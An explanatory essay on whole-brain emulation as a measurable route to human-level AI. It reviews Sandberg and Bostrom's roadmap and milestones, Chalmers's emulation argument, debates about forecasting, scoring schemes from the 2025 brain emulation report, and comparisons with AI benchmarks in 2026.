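# Whole-brain emulation as a measurable path to human-level AI

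## What is whole-brain emulation, and when would it count as human-level AI?

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology that would scan a brain in enough detail to capture how its parts connect and behave, then model it in software. The model would run by the same internal causes as the original brain, so it would act essentially as that brain would. In science fiction, this is called uploading. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a workshop at Oxford in May 2007, is the technical roadmap from which later authors take their terms. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews what has happened since. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the report estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the goal.

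Sandberg and Bostrom argue that to emulate a brain, a builder needs a database of its low-level parts and the update rules by which neurons and synapses change state from moment to moment. On their view, the builder doesn't need to explain why that arrangement produces thought. They concede that some understanding of function is necessary to know which data to collect and how to test the result.

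### The parts of a brain

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own along another fibre, the axon, often to thousands of other cells. Most neurons signal by spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. A spike either happens or does not, so a neuron's signal varies in the timing and rate of its spikes. In human cortex and hippocampus (a region important for memory), baseline rates often average between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second.

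A synapse is the junction where one neuron influences another. When a spike arrives, the sending side releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron either more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength. The human neocortex alone has about 164 trillion of them, give or take 17 percent.

Plasticity is change in the strength or number of synapses caused by activity. Neuroscientists consider it the main physical basis of learning and memory, so a model with fixed synapses could learn little that lasts.

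Neuromodulation is chemical signalling that alters how whole groups of neurons respond. Dopamine and serotonin work this way, as do neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, which act in the worm over seconds to hours. Some neuromodulatory signalling bypasses synapses and does not appear in a wiring map.

Most of the research concerns five organisms. The worm's neuron count below is the one Sandberg and Bostrom use, and the other figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

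| Organism | Neurons | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 (whole body) | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ |
| Adult fruit fly | 130,000 to 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420 to 460 mm³ |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1.2 million mm³ |

The number of neurons grows roughly 500-fold from worm to fly and again from fly to mouse, then about 1,200-fold from mouse to human. The usual human figure of 86 billion is less certain than its constant repetition suggests. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) argues that nobody can properly justify it and that estimates run from 61 to 99 billion. The worm's count is close to exact, though Zanichelli and colleagues put it at 300. The worm is also unusual in that only a few of its neurons seem to spike.

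### Simulation and emulation

In computing, an emulator is a program that lets one machine run software written for another, such as an old games console. It reproduces the console's processor and memory step by step and ignores the currents inside the chips. Sandberg and Bostrom carry the word over to brains, and in a footnote they make its difference from "simulation" exact. Take a system S with an internal state x, an input I and an output O. One function, f, gives the next state, and another, g, reads the output off the current state:

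x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

A model T has its own state X and its own functions F and G. T simulates S if it produces the same outputs as S, within a tolerance, when given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. For T to emulate S, F must also be the same function as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This condition excludes models that produce the right outputs only because someone chose a clever G to read them off unrelated machinery. A printed times table matches a pocket calculator on every product up to 12 × 12, but it can't be used to calculate products beyond that.

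The definition is too strict for brains if read literally. A chaotic system diverges from any copy that starts in even a slightly different state, and Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even a network of three neurons can be chaotic. They suggest a weaker standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the model does is something the original might have done. A fair test would therefore compare the emulation with the spread of behaviour the animal itself would show, rather than require it to match the animal spike for spike over an hour.

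Zanichelli and colleagues keep the 2008 distinction and illustrate it with a thought experiment about a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the writer's style and opinions, and it may be convincing on subjects like those in the diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the stored trace, or find that there was none. The language model can't do this because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. More text would surely narrow the gap, but the result would still be a model of the person's output.

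A simulation can be as capable as an emulation. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. A system is human-level AI if it can do and learn roughly the full range of cognitive work that a human can, whereas an emulation is defined by how it works. A perfect emulation of a fly would be nowhere near human-level AI, and a system could reach human level with nothing in it that resembles a neuron.

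An emulation reproduces the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail, and how fine that level must be is an open empirical question. Schons would require at least a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate modelling of neural activity, and plasticity. He knows of no existing model with all of these. Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for what they call a "minimal brain emulation", and they class any model that falls short as a simulation, however good its outputs. They define faithfulness separately, as how closely the model's predictions match the animal, so a model can meet the minimum without being faithful. They also reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 percent of the animal's neurons, which is useful because the field applies the phrase loosely.

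### Scanning, translating and running

Scanning turns a brain into data. In the approach that Sandberg and Bostrom thought most plausible, technicians chemically fix a dead brain to preserve its fine structure, cut it into pieces and image each one, keeping track of how fibres connect across each cut. The thinnest axons, and the narrow necks of the spines on which many synapses sit, can measure 50 nanometres or less, so the scan needs a resolution of about 5 nanometres. Electron microscopy, which images thin sections with electrons, can achieve this. The scan must also capture functional information, meaning visible signs of what each cell and synapse does. Electron microscopy is weaker at this because it captures little of the tissue's chemistry.

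Translation turns the images into a model. Software corrects distortions, removes noise, fills in missing data and traces each neuron through the stack. It then has to find the synapses, sort the cells into types and estimate the functional parameters, which are numbers such as synaptic strength and excitability that describe how each neuron and synapse behaves. A mathematical model of neural activity supplies the update rules. Schons describes each digital neuron as a formula with adjustable numbers. Even a neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of these, and detailed versions often have millions. He thinks the central difficulty of emulation is getting the data to set them correctly.

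Running the model takes memory to hold it, processors to update it and enough bandwidth to carry signals between the processors. It also takes a simulated or robotic body and some surroundings, because a brain without senses or muscles produces no behaviour to compare with an animal's. Schons estimates that a fairly simple digital neuron needs between 1 and 100 kilobytes of memory and one to ten million operations a second. At that level of detail, a fly-sized model fits on consumer gaming hardware, while a human-sized one would probably need all the computing power of a large data centre.

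Zanichelli and colleagues (2025) divide the work differently, into recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and emulation with embodiment. The 2008 list has no separate heading for recording from living animals. Sandberg and Bostrom relied on the scan to supply the functional properties, though they counted whether it could do so among their main uncertainties. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge, which partly explains why they give live recording the same rank as mapping.

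### Which level of success would be human-level AI?

Sandberg and Bostrom list nine success criteria, from an inventory of parts up to the survival of a person. The last column of the table applies the definition of human-level AI to each criterion, assuming the brain is human.

| Level | Name | What it requires | Human-level AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all objects at some size scale, with their properties and interactions | No |
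| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain | No |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, with an entry for each low-level object | No |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with a substantial range of basic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep or a waking state | No |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of the species | Yes |
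| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills | Yes, if it also meets level 4 |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | Acceptance in a social role, such as doing every task in a normally human job | Depends on the range of roles |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective states of the same kind as the original's | Separate question |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Continuation of the original person | Separate question |

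No simulation runs at levels 1a to 2. Sandberg and Bostrom value these levels as milestones but do not count them as emulation. A finished connectome of a human brain, the map of all its neurons and synapses, would fall within these levels and would do no cognitive work.

Level 3 is easier to misjudge because a model at this level produces activity that looks like a brain's. But the criterion requires only basic activity typical of the species, and a model that did nothing except sleep and wake could meet much of it. Human-sized simulations with realistic rhythms are therefore weak evidence of human-level ability.

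A level 4 emulation, which models a human brain with the full range of human behaviour and full learning capacity, is the first to fit the definition of human-level AI almost word for word. Learning matters as much as behaviour, so a model that could pass for an adult for an afternoon but could not learn a new skill over the following month would fail. A species-generic emulation assembled from data on many brains, however, might start without any person's education and have to be taught first.

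The definition of human-level AI doesn't require a particular person's memories, so level 5 is more than the goal requires. Taken alone, level 5 is also an awkward standard, because the emulation's activity only has to be more similar to the original brain's than to any other brain's, and a fairly poor copy could manage that. If the levels form a hierarchy, as Sandberg and Bostrom present them, level 5 includes level 4. In practice the two might arrive together, because every scan is of a particular individual. An emulation at level 6a would count as human-level AI if it could fill any role in the full range of human work, rather than just one.

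None of the levels requires a particular speed, and Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly allow an emulation to run slower or faster than its original. A human emulation running at a hundredth of natural speed would count as human-level AI in principle, but it would need more than three months to do a day's work.

### From emulation to the possibility of AI

The philosopher David Chalmers turned these ideas into an explicit argument. In the version that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out, "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and the steps are as follows:

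1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate that machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. Defeaters are whatever stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. He bases the first premise on biology, in which every organ appears to be a system of law-governed parts interacting in law-governed ways. He supports the second by arguing that one can simulate microphysical processes, and therefore any machine made of them, as closely as one likes, and that science keeps getting better at modelling biological machines. The third follows if an emulation would replicate approximate patterns of human behaviour and such behaviour is enough for AI.

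Several well-known critics of AI reject at least one premise. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, and Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus held that no computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers answers that an AI need not be a classical computer, or a computer at all. If thought depends on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could in principle build something that uses the same processes. This reply defends the possibility of AI, but it gives less support to whole-brain emulation, which would run a brain as software. *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry, describes consciousness as perhaps the most debated point. Chalmers removes it from the argument by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour.

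Chalmers thinks that perhaps the most important remaining objection is that the brain may not be a purely mechanical system. If something nonphysical helps produce behaviour, a copy of the brain's physical parts would leave it out, and nobody could be sure of reproducing it by other means. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism, the view that the mental is not wholly physical, but he sees little evidence for the strong form this objection needs, though he does not call the matter settled. Anyone who accepts that physical causes are enough to explain behaviour can set the objection aside.

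Most of the practical doubt concerns the second premise. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves warn that a process can be computable without being feasible to compute, and Chalmers had the impression that most neuroscientists found the dates then predicted for a human emulation too optimistic. His argument also does not show that AI will first arrive through emulation. He names machine learning and artificial evolution among the other routes.

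Sandberg and Bostrom break the claim that whole-brain emulation is feasible into assumptions that experiments could contradict. Brain activity must be computable, at least in every respect that affects behaviour. Scientists must be able to understand the brain's components well enough to model them, and the model must run on a computer that could be built. Modelling the brain and some parts of the body must be enough. Finally, there must be scale separation, meaning a level of detail at which a model can predict the brain's behaviour without including anything finer. They accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

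## Why might this path be easier to measure than others?

The claim that emulation is unusually easy to measure goes back to the introduction of the 2008 roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom call emulation a formidable problem, but say its goal seems well-defined and reachable by extrapolating current technology. They contrast this with artificial intelligence, for which "we do not have any clear metric of how far we are from success". The Oxford Martin School's *Workshop*, a notice of the 2007 meeting behind the roadmap, contains the same phrase about the goal but not the comparison with AI.

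A team that has imaged one cubic millimetre of human brain can say that about 1.2 million remain. In 2008, a researcher whose program had just learned a new game could say that it beat the previous year's program, but could not tell what fraction of the progress needed for human-level AI had been made.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that emulation mostly means scaling up existing technologies such as microscopy and large simulations of cortex, which might make it largely an engineering problem and so more predictable than other kinds of AI. Bostrom added in *Superintelligence* (2014) that emulation depends more on technological capability and less on theoretical insight than AI does. He could rule out an early arrival of emulation with some confidence because several technologies it needs plainly did not exist yet, whereas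 somebody might in principle discover the right idea for AI at any time.

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) gives the most general version of the argument, which rests on a distinction between grind and insight. Grind is work that will succeed given enough effort and money, while insight requires a new idea. People forecast grind tolerably well. Video game publishers, for example, often miss their release dates, but rarely by an enormous margin. Mathematicians, by contrast, rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. A forecast based on grind therefore deserves trust only if the forecaster has shown that grind is enough, and Armstrong and Sotala thought the emulation roadmap was one of the few to make that case convincingly. They also credited it with testable predictions along the way. Research on expert judgement suggests that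 this matters, because experts do best when they get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts.

This endorsement is weaker than it looks. Armstrong and Sotala put off their analysis of the emulation case to a later paper. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeats the verdict in almost the same words, but none of its five case studies concerns emulation. Armstrong also worked at the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom and had commented on their roadmap. The 2012 paper's finding that experts' dates for AI look just like non-experts' is also wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The data separated predictions that relied on expert authority from those that didn't, rather than experts from non-experts. The argument about grind does not depend on that finding.

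### The premises

None of these authors sets the argument out in steps, but it seems to need five premises:

1. The target exists, and investigators can inspect it.
2. Builders need to understand the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change state, but not how the whole produces thought.
3. The work divides into capabilities that people can measure separately.
4. Smaller brains offer rehearsals for the human one.
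5. A finite level of detail is enough, and experiments can find it.

One advantage of emulation is that the brain being copied can be inspected. Researchers can compare an emulation with the original cell by cell, as well as by behavior. However, the most plausible kind of scan destroys the brain, so by the time an individual emulation runs, it can only be compared with recordings made beforehand or with other animals of the same species.

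The premise about understanding is bolder. Sandberg and Bostrom illustrate it with coherent oscillations, which are rhythms shared by groups of neurons. Suppose these rhythms help the brain bind separate features into one concept, and that they arise from the properties of neurons and their connections. A correct model of the neurons and connections would then produce the rhythms even if its builders didn't know about them. Researchers could test this by building a model from measured parts, without tuning it to produce a known large-scale pattern, and checking whether the pattern appears.

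The roadmap breaks scanning, translation and running into twenty capabilities. Most can advance independently or in clusters that help one another, as better microscopes and better image processing do, so Sandberg and Bostrom see no single technology that everything else must wait for. Some capabilities can be measured in natural units, such as nanometres of resolution, cubic millimetres of tissue, bytes of storage or operations per second. Partial progress is harder to measure for those without natural units, such as "mathematical model".

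Rehearsal on animal brains is easier to quantify. In the figures Sandberg and Bostrom cite, a mouse brain has about 0.1 percent as many synapses as a human brain, a rat brain 0.26 percent, a cat brain 3 percent and a macaque brain 14 percent. If the computing load is proportional to the number of synapses, a mouse emulation would need about a thousandth of the computing power of a human one at the same level of detail. Attempting one would also show whether the methods work on a mammal's brain at all.

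The animal emulations that serve as rehearsals for a human one may not arrive at a steady pace. If computing power matures last, Sandberg and Bostrom expect emulations of increasingly complex animals to appear one after another. If scan interpretation or neural modelling matures last, there may already be enough scanners and computers to move quickly from simple to complex organisms. The milestones would then be just as well defined but would give much less warning.

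The last premise assumes scale separation. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants put the level of detail needed somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations inside each part of a cell. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need the states or locations of protein complexes. To settle the matter, the roadmap proposes modelling the same small system at several resolutions and comparing each model with the original. If a coarse model reproduces the functions that matter, the finer detail is unnecessary, at least for that system.

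### Falsifiable design

To avoid loose speculation about a technology nobody has built, Sandberg and Bostrom adopted a standard from computer scientist Nick Szabo's *Falsifiable design* (2007). Szabo starts from patent law, which requires inventors to describe an invention well enough for another engineer in the field to build it, a requirement called enablement. Futuristic designs, such as Freeman Dyson's sphere around a star and Eric Drexler's machine that assembles molecules, fail this test because nobody can build them from their descriptions.

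Szabo proposes relaxing the requirement so that the description of a theoretical technology should enable a research programme rather than a device. The experiments should either lead to a working invention or show that the design probably can't work. Designers must therefore identify untested claims, map the uncertainties and propose experiments to reduce them. Unless they do, he says, nobody should rely on the proposal for any important decision. He regards designs that can't be tested, for whatever reason, as entertaining science fiction.

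Szabo asks for less evidence in some fields than in others. Patent law already requires much less detail in predictable fields, such as software and mechanics, than in chemistry or biology, and he thinks the difference matters even more for technologies that don't exist yet. The Apollo programme was unusually safe to predict because orbital mechanics is simple physics and much of the rocketry was a matter of scaling up. Forecasts that depend on new materials or new chemistry become uncertain much faster.

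Emulation requires both computer engineering, to store and update a very large model, and biology, to find out what a synapse will do next. The argument from predictability is therefore strongest for the engineering.

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap is a serious attempt to meet Szabo's standard, and some of its tests are good. To find out whether images reveal function, they suggest scanning a piece of nervous system whose function researchers already know and trying to deduce that function from the images alone. They also suggest growing artificial neurons in software, cutting the result into virtual slices, and checking whether the tracing programs recover the original network. In both tests the correct answer is known in advance, so a team could clearly fail.

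The search for the right level of detail is harder to falsify. A model that works shows that its level was fine enough for that system. But if a model of a fly circuit fails, the level may have been too coarse, the functional parameters wrong, or the scan incomplete, and a proponent can always answer that the next model should include more detail. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution and then simplifying it until its behaviour changes. This would remove much of the ambiguity, but it requires a very detailed model that already works. They also describe no experiment that would tell researchers when to stop looking for a suitable level.

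### Measured inputs and unknown distances

Progress on one input to emulation can overstate progress towards emulation itself. Researchers published a map of the wiring of the whole nervous system of the worm C. elegans in 1986. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom noted that the field still lacked detailed measurements of how the worm's neurons behave electrically, probably because the cells are so small and hard to study. Anyone who judged progress by the share of wiring mapped would have wrongly concluded, throughout those 22 years, that the worm emulation was finished.

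The computing estimates also depend on how much detail an emulation needs. The roadmap gauges the distance to a human emulation by counting the quantities a model must store and update, then comparing the total with what computers can do. A spiking network would need about 8,000 terabytes of memory and 10^18 operations a second. Adding the chemistry inside cells raises these estimates to a million terabytes and 10^25 operations a second. Both levels of detail lie within the range that most of the workshop favoured, but their estimates of processing power differ by a factor of ten million. Today's computers can be measured precisely, but nobody knows which estimate to compare them with until the necessary level of detail is known.

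Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that forecasting is weakest for technologies more or less specific to emulation, such as reading functional properties from images, identifying cell types automatically, estimating parameters and handling tissue in bulk. These are the hardest to forecast because few people work on them and there is little outside demand. Computers, by contrast, improve because of mass markets unrelated to brains, and past trends give some guide to their future. Money can buy more microscopes and processors fairly easily, but according to the roadmap it does less to fill gaps in neuroscientific understanding, which may require what Armstrong and Sotala call insight.

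The roadmap has two phases, and progress is much easier to measure in the second. In the first phase, researchers develop the basic methods and find out whether emulation is feasible and at what level of detail, so they are still learning what they have to measure. In the second, they have an automated process that turns tissue into a running model, and they apply it to larger and larger brains. At that point they could reasonably report the cost per cubic millimetre and the volume still to scan.

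Emulation may also require more understanding than this argument assumes. Learning the update rules is a modest task if most of them are simple and common to many cells. But if there are many rules, each specific to a type of synapse or dependent on chemistry over hours, discovering them means solving a large and unknown number of research problems. The distinction between "parts and local rules" and "how the brain works" would still make sense, but it would no longer make the work predictable.

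Researchers have trusted a well-organised plan too much before. Armstrong and colleagues examine the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, whose organisers expected ten people to make significant progress on language, abstraction and self-improving machines in two months. The organisers, who included Claude Shannon and Marvin Minsky, had direct experience of computing, and their plan divided the problem sensibly. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time, and that it was wildly wrong. In their view, the organisers had formal models of some aspects of thought and assumed they could extend these to the rest. Someone with good equations for some aspects of a neuron could make the same mistake, but an emulator can check against a real neuron and so should at least discover it. Still, dividing a problem into parts does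 not show how big each part is. Sandberg (2014), in a later working paper, says human emulation may not be feasible even in theory.

### The comparison with AI in 2026

The other half of the 2008 claim, about AI, has not held up well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this "time horizon" at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, which leaves most of the increase intact. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into an index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 on this index, and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives the model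 of that name 167.

These are measurements of what the systems can do, repeated over years on a common scale. Emulation has no equivalent measure of how much of an animal's behaviour and learning the best model reproduces. Its long-running measurements are of inputs, such as tissue scanned, neurons recorded and processing power.

Tests of AI also have weaknesses, because they can't measure further progress once models saturate them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had already reached that limit. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent on a corrected set in September 2026.

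None of these tests defines human-level AI either. Epoch's index has no score that marks human level, and nobody has agreed on a time horizon that does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard supporting software and 99.9 percent with software that used features designed by OpenAI. The foundation said it was not claiming that the model had reached general intelligence.

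Emulation has an advantage here, but a smaller one than the roadmap implies. To establish that a human emulation had the full range of human behaviour and learning, examiners would need much the same sort of tests they now give language models. But they could also compare the emulation's internal activity with that of the original brain, and they could validate the whole method beforehand by emulating animals and checking their behaviour against that of the real animals. AI developers have neither kind of evidence. Small language models can't validate a method in this way, because they have no original to match.

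Physical measurements are also better for showing that emulation is not close than for showing that it has been achieved. Nobody can emulate a human brain without the data to build the model, so a human emulation is not close while those data are missing. Other paths to human-level AI can't be ruled out this way, because nobody has a list of the components such a system must have. But having the scans and computers for an emulation will not show that the model works.

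## What are the milestones, and what counts as reaching one?

Sandberg and Bostrom listed fifteen milestones between the neuroscience of 2008 and an emulated human. The first ten are preparatory steps, and the last five are emulations of whole animals, from a worm up to a human. Each milestone has a short definition but no numerical threshold, so it isn't always obvious when somebody has reached one.

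### The 2008 milestones in order

The list opens with ground-truth models, which are systems that researchers already understand well enough to check a scan, its interpretation or a simulation against the right answer. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the retina especially promising because it is accessible, well studied and not too complicated. Cortical columns attract plenty of research, but in 2008 neuroscientists knew too little about their inputs, outputs and function to use them as good test cases.

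The next milestone is finding the right level of simulation, which means establishing whether brains have scale separation and, if so, at what level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom contrast lasers with turbulent fluids. Physicists can predict how a laser's light grows and decays without following individual atoms, but they can't predict turbulence without simulating the small-scale motion too. Which of these a brain resembles is not obvious. In one experiment the roadmap cites, stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so very small disturbances can sometimes change behaviour. If researchers don't find an early answer, they will have to work at several levels at once.

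Four further milestones are useful side projects:

- **Full cell simulation** models everything in one cell. Emulation doesn't strictly need it, but it would be good practice for large simulations.
- **Body simulation** gives the model animal an adequate body and surroundings. The ideal demonstration would be to connect a real animal to the simulated body and fool it.
- **Simulation hardware** means special-purpose computers, if ordinary ones prove inadequate or inefficient.
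- **Organism simulation** puts neural control, body and environment together for a whole animal, using general data about the species.

Sandberg and Bostrom say an organism simulation isn't a true emulation because it copies no particular individual. But if a model built from pooled data showed a species' full range of behaviour and learning, it would meet their success criterion for a species-generic emulation while counting as a simulation on their milestone list.

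To demonstrate function deduction, researchers would have to show that scan data reveal all the relevant functional properties at the chosen level. A complete inventory is a database of every component of a neural system at some resolution. The 1986 wiring map of the worm did not reach this milestone because it lacked the electrical behaviour of the worm's cells and synapses.

An automated pipeline would take in a tissue sample and produce a simulation of that tissue "without major human intervention". The roadmap does not define "major", though a process that relied on hundreds of people to correct its tracing errors would presumably fail. Partial emulation would then apply the method to one neural system, such as a retina, a cluster of invertebrate neurons or a circuit in the visual cortex, using data from one scanned brain.

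The first whole-animal milestone is an emulation of a eutelic organism, one with a fixed nervous system, such as *C. elegans*. Sandberg and Bostrom allow that researchers might skip it and start with a more complex invertebrate. The invertebrate milestone is an emulated snail or insect that can learn. Emulating a mouse or rat would then prove that the approach works for a mammal's neuroanatomy. Emulating larger mammals would provide more evidence about how well individuality, memory and skills survive the process, and would let researchers investigate safety concerns. The final milestone is a human emulation that can interact with people.

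### What can proceed in parallel

The automated pipeline separates the roadmap's two phases. Before it exists, most of the work can proceed in parallel. One laboratory can simulate a fly's body while another records from retinal neurons and a third improves a microscope. Imperfect methods can be useful at this stage. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the tissue preparation methods of 2008 were probably too crude for a whole brain but good enough to start developing three-dimensional microscopy on small systems.

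The animal emulations depend on one another more, because each shows whether the method is ready for a larger brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom warn that even when the work goes on in parallel, one slow field can hold back the others by reducing demand for their results, and therefore their funding. A count of finished milestones could also look impressive even if nobody knew how to determine a synapse's strength from an image.

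The roadmap also treats validation as a separate technology that emulation needs. Researchers would have to validate the scan, its interpretation, the neuroscience models, the software that implements them and finally the emulation itself. Neuroscientists already check their results, but Sandberg and Bostrom thought they did so unsystematically. An undetected scanning error can look like a fault in the neuron model several steps later.

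### Grading models between milestones

Zanichelli and colleagues provide a way to grade unfinished models, which the 2008 list lacks. They describe seven dimensions for how a model represents the brain and four for what it does. In the table below, a point neuron is a neuron modelled as a single unit, while a compartment model divides it into several electrically linked parts. The last column comes from the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which lists the requirements for a "minimal brain emulation".

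| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Minimum for an emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial | Simple statistical rules | Detailed statistics or partial connectome | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Accurate connectome |
| Neurons included | Small circuit | One or more brain areas | About the whole brain | About the whole body | About the whole brain |
| Cell types | One | Excitatory and inhibitory | Some subclasses | Diverse, possibly with non-neuronal cells | Diversity of cell types |
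| Neuron model | Unspecified | Firing rates without spikes | Point neurons | Compartment models | At least point neurons |
| Plasticity | None | Limited, such as short-term changes | More extensive, such as changes that depend on spike timing | Full, with growth and loss of connections | None listed |
| Neuromodulation | None | One modulator | Several interacting modulators | Interacting systems with feedback | None listed |
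| Time resolution | None or very coarse | Hundreds of milliseconds or slower | Timescale of spikes | Microseconds or faster | Timescale of spikes |

The four output dimensions are behavioural complexity, personality, the range of situations the model can handle, and how long its learning lasts. The situations range from a few that resemble the model's data to ones entirely outside it. Learning ranges from none, through seconds and days, to years. These steps suit some species better than others. For example, a fruit fly lives for a few months at most, so even a real fly could not earn the top mark for learning.

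The definition of a minimal brain emulation doesn't include plasticity or neuromodulation. A fly model with fixed synapses could therefore meet it but fail the 2008 invertebrate milestone, which requires learning. Schons, who co-wrote the report, asks for both plasticity and neuromodulation in his own essay. The lower threshold is a reasonable way to sort existing models, but meeting it would be a much smaller achievement than the name suggests.

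The definition of "whole brain" varies too. The full report requires 90 percent of an animal's neurons, while the website requires 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. A model of a fly with 140,000 neurons could therefore leave out 14,000 under the report's definition and 7,000 under the website's. The volume condition helps because neurons aren't evenly packed, and a model could otherwise reach the target while ignoring a large, sparse region. Neither definition specifies which neurons may be missing. The cells that release a particular neuromodulator can be a tiny minority, so a model could omit them all and still count as whole-brain. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, the report's announcement, also applies the 95 percent rule to recordings, and finds that no experiment has met it at the resolution of single neurons and spikes.

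Zanichelli and colleagues scored published models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model scored highly on all of them, and some dimensions were missing from every model. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report, describes twelve landmark simulations as generally strong on connectivity but limited in behavioural validation.

### Why an average score misleads

Suppose two teams have each built a fly model from an accurate connectome, using point neurons. Team A put its effort into cell types and neuromodulation and kept the strength of every synapse fixed. Team B modeled both less thoroughly but let its synapses change strength according to the timing of spikes. The models and their scores on the seven dimensions of representation are invented.

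| Dimension | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 3 | 3 |
| Neurons included | 2 | 2 |
| Cell types | 3 | 2 |
| Neuron model | 2 | 2 |
| Plasticity | 0 | 2 |
| Neuromodulation | 2 | 1 |
| Time resolution | 2 | 2 |
| **Average** | **2.0** | **2.0** |

A real fly learns to avoid an odour that has been paired several times with a mild electric shock. In model A, the strength of each synapse never changes. Activity circulating in the network might carry a trace of the shock for a while, but once it dies away, the model will respond to the odour as it did before. Model B has a plasticity rule that gives it a mechanism for learning, but it might also fail to learn because the rule could be wrong.

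Team A could upgrade its neuron model, neuromodulation and time resolution to the maximum, which would raise its average to 2.4, well ahead of model B. Its model still couldn't form a lasting memory, because extra detail elsewhere can't make up for the missing plasticity.

A better rule would set a required level for each dimension at each milestone. A model would be a candidate for a milestone only if it scored at least the required level on every dimension. The minimal brain emulation already works this way. The required level of plasticity might be zero for a grooming reflex that lasts a second, but it must be above zero for the invertebrate milestone.

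Nobody yet knows most of the required levels. The scores also only rank the options, so there is no reason to think that moving from firing rates to point neurons is worth as much as adding a second neuromodulator. The same problem affects finer choices. Linssen and Koene (2025) say in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that it isn't clear in advance whether doubling the number of compartments in a neuron model should count for as much as storing its numbers more precisely.

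### Grading the measurements

Another way to judge a model is by the data behind it. *Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement*, a 2026 review by Ruohan Zhang and colleagues in Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering, takes this approach to the "digital twin brain", a model of one living person's brain that changes as new measurements of the person come in. According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, the review proposes a "measurement-defined emulation scale". On this scale, the fidelity a model can achieve depends on the resolution and completeness of the available biological measurements, and on whether researchers can keep updating them, rather than on the number of simulated neurons.

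Headlines about the size of simulations can mislead. Researchers can map every synapse in a worm, so a model of its 302 neurons may rest on better data than a model of the human brain's 86 billion. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports that a review classes current systems as partial, simulation-based counterparts of a brain, because they reproduce some of its structure or activity but don't continuously track it.

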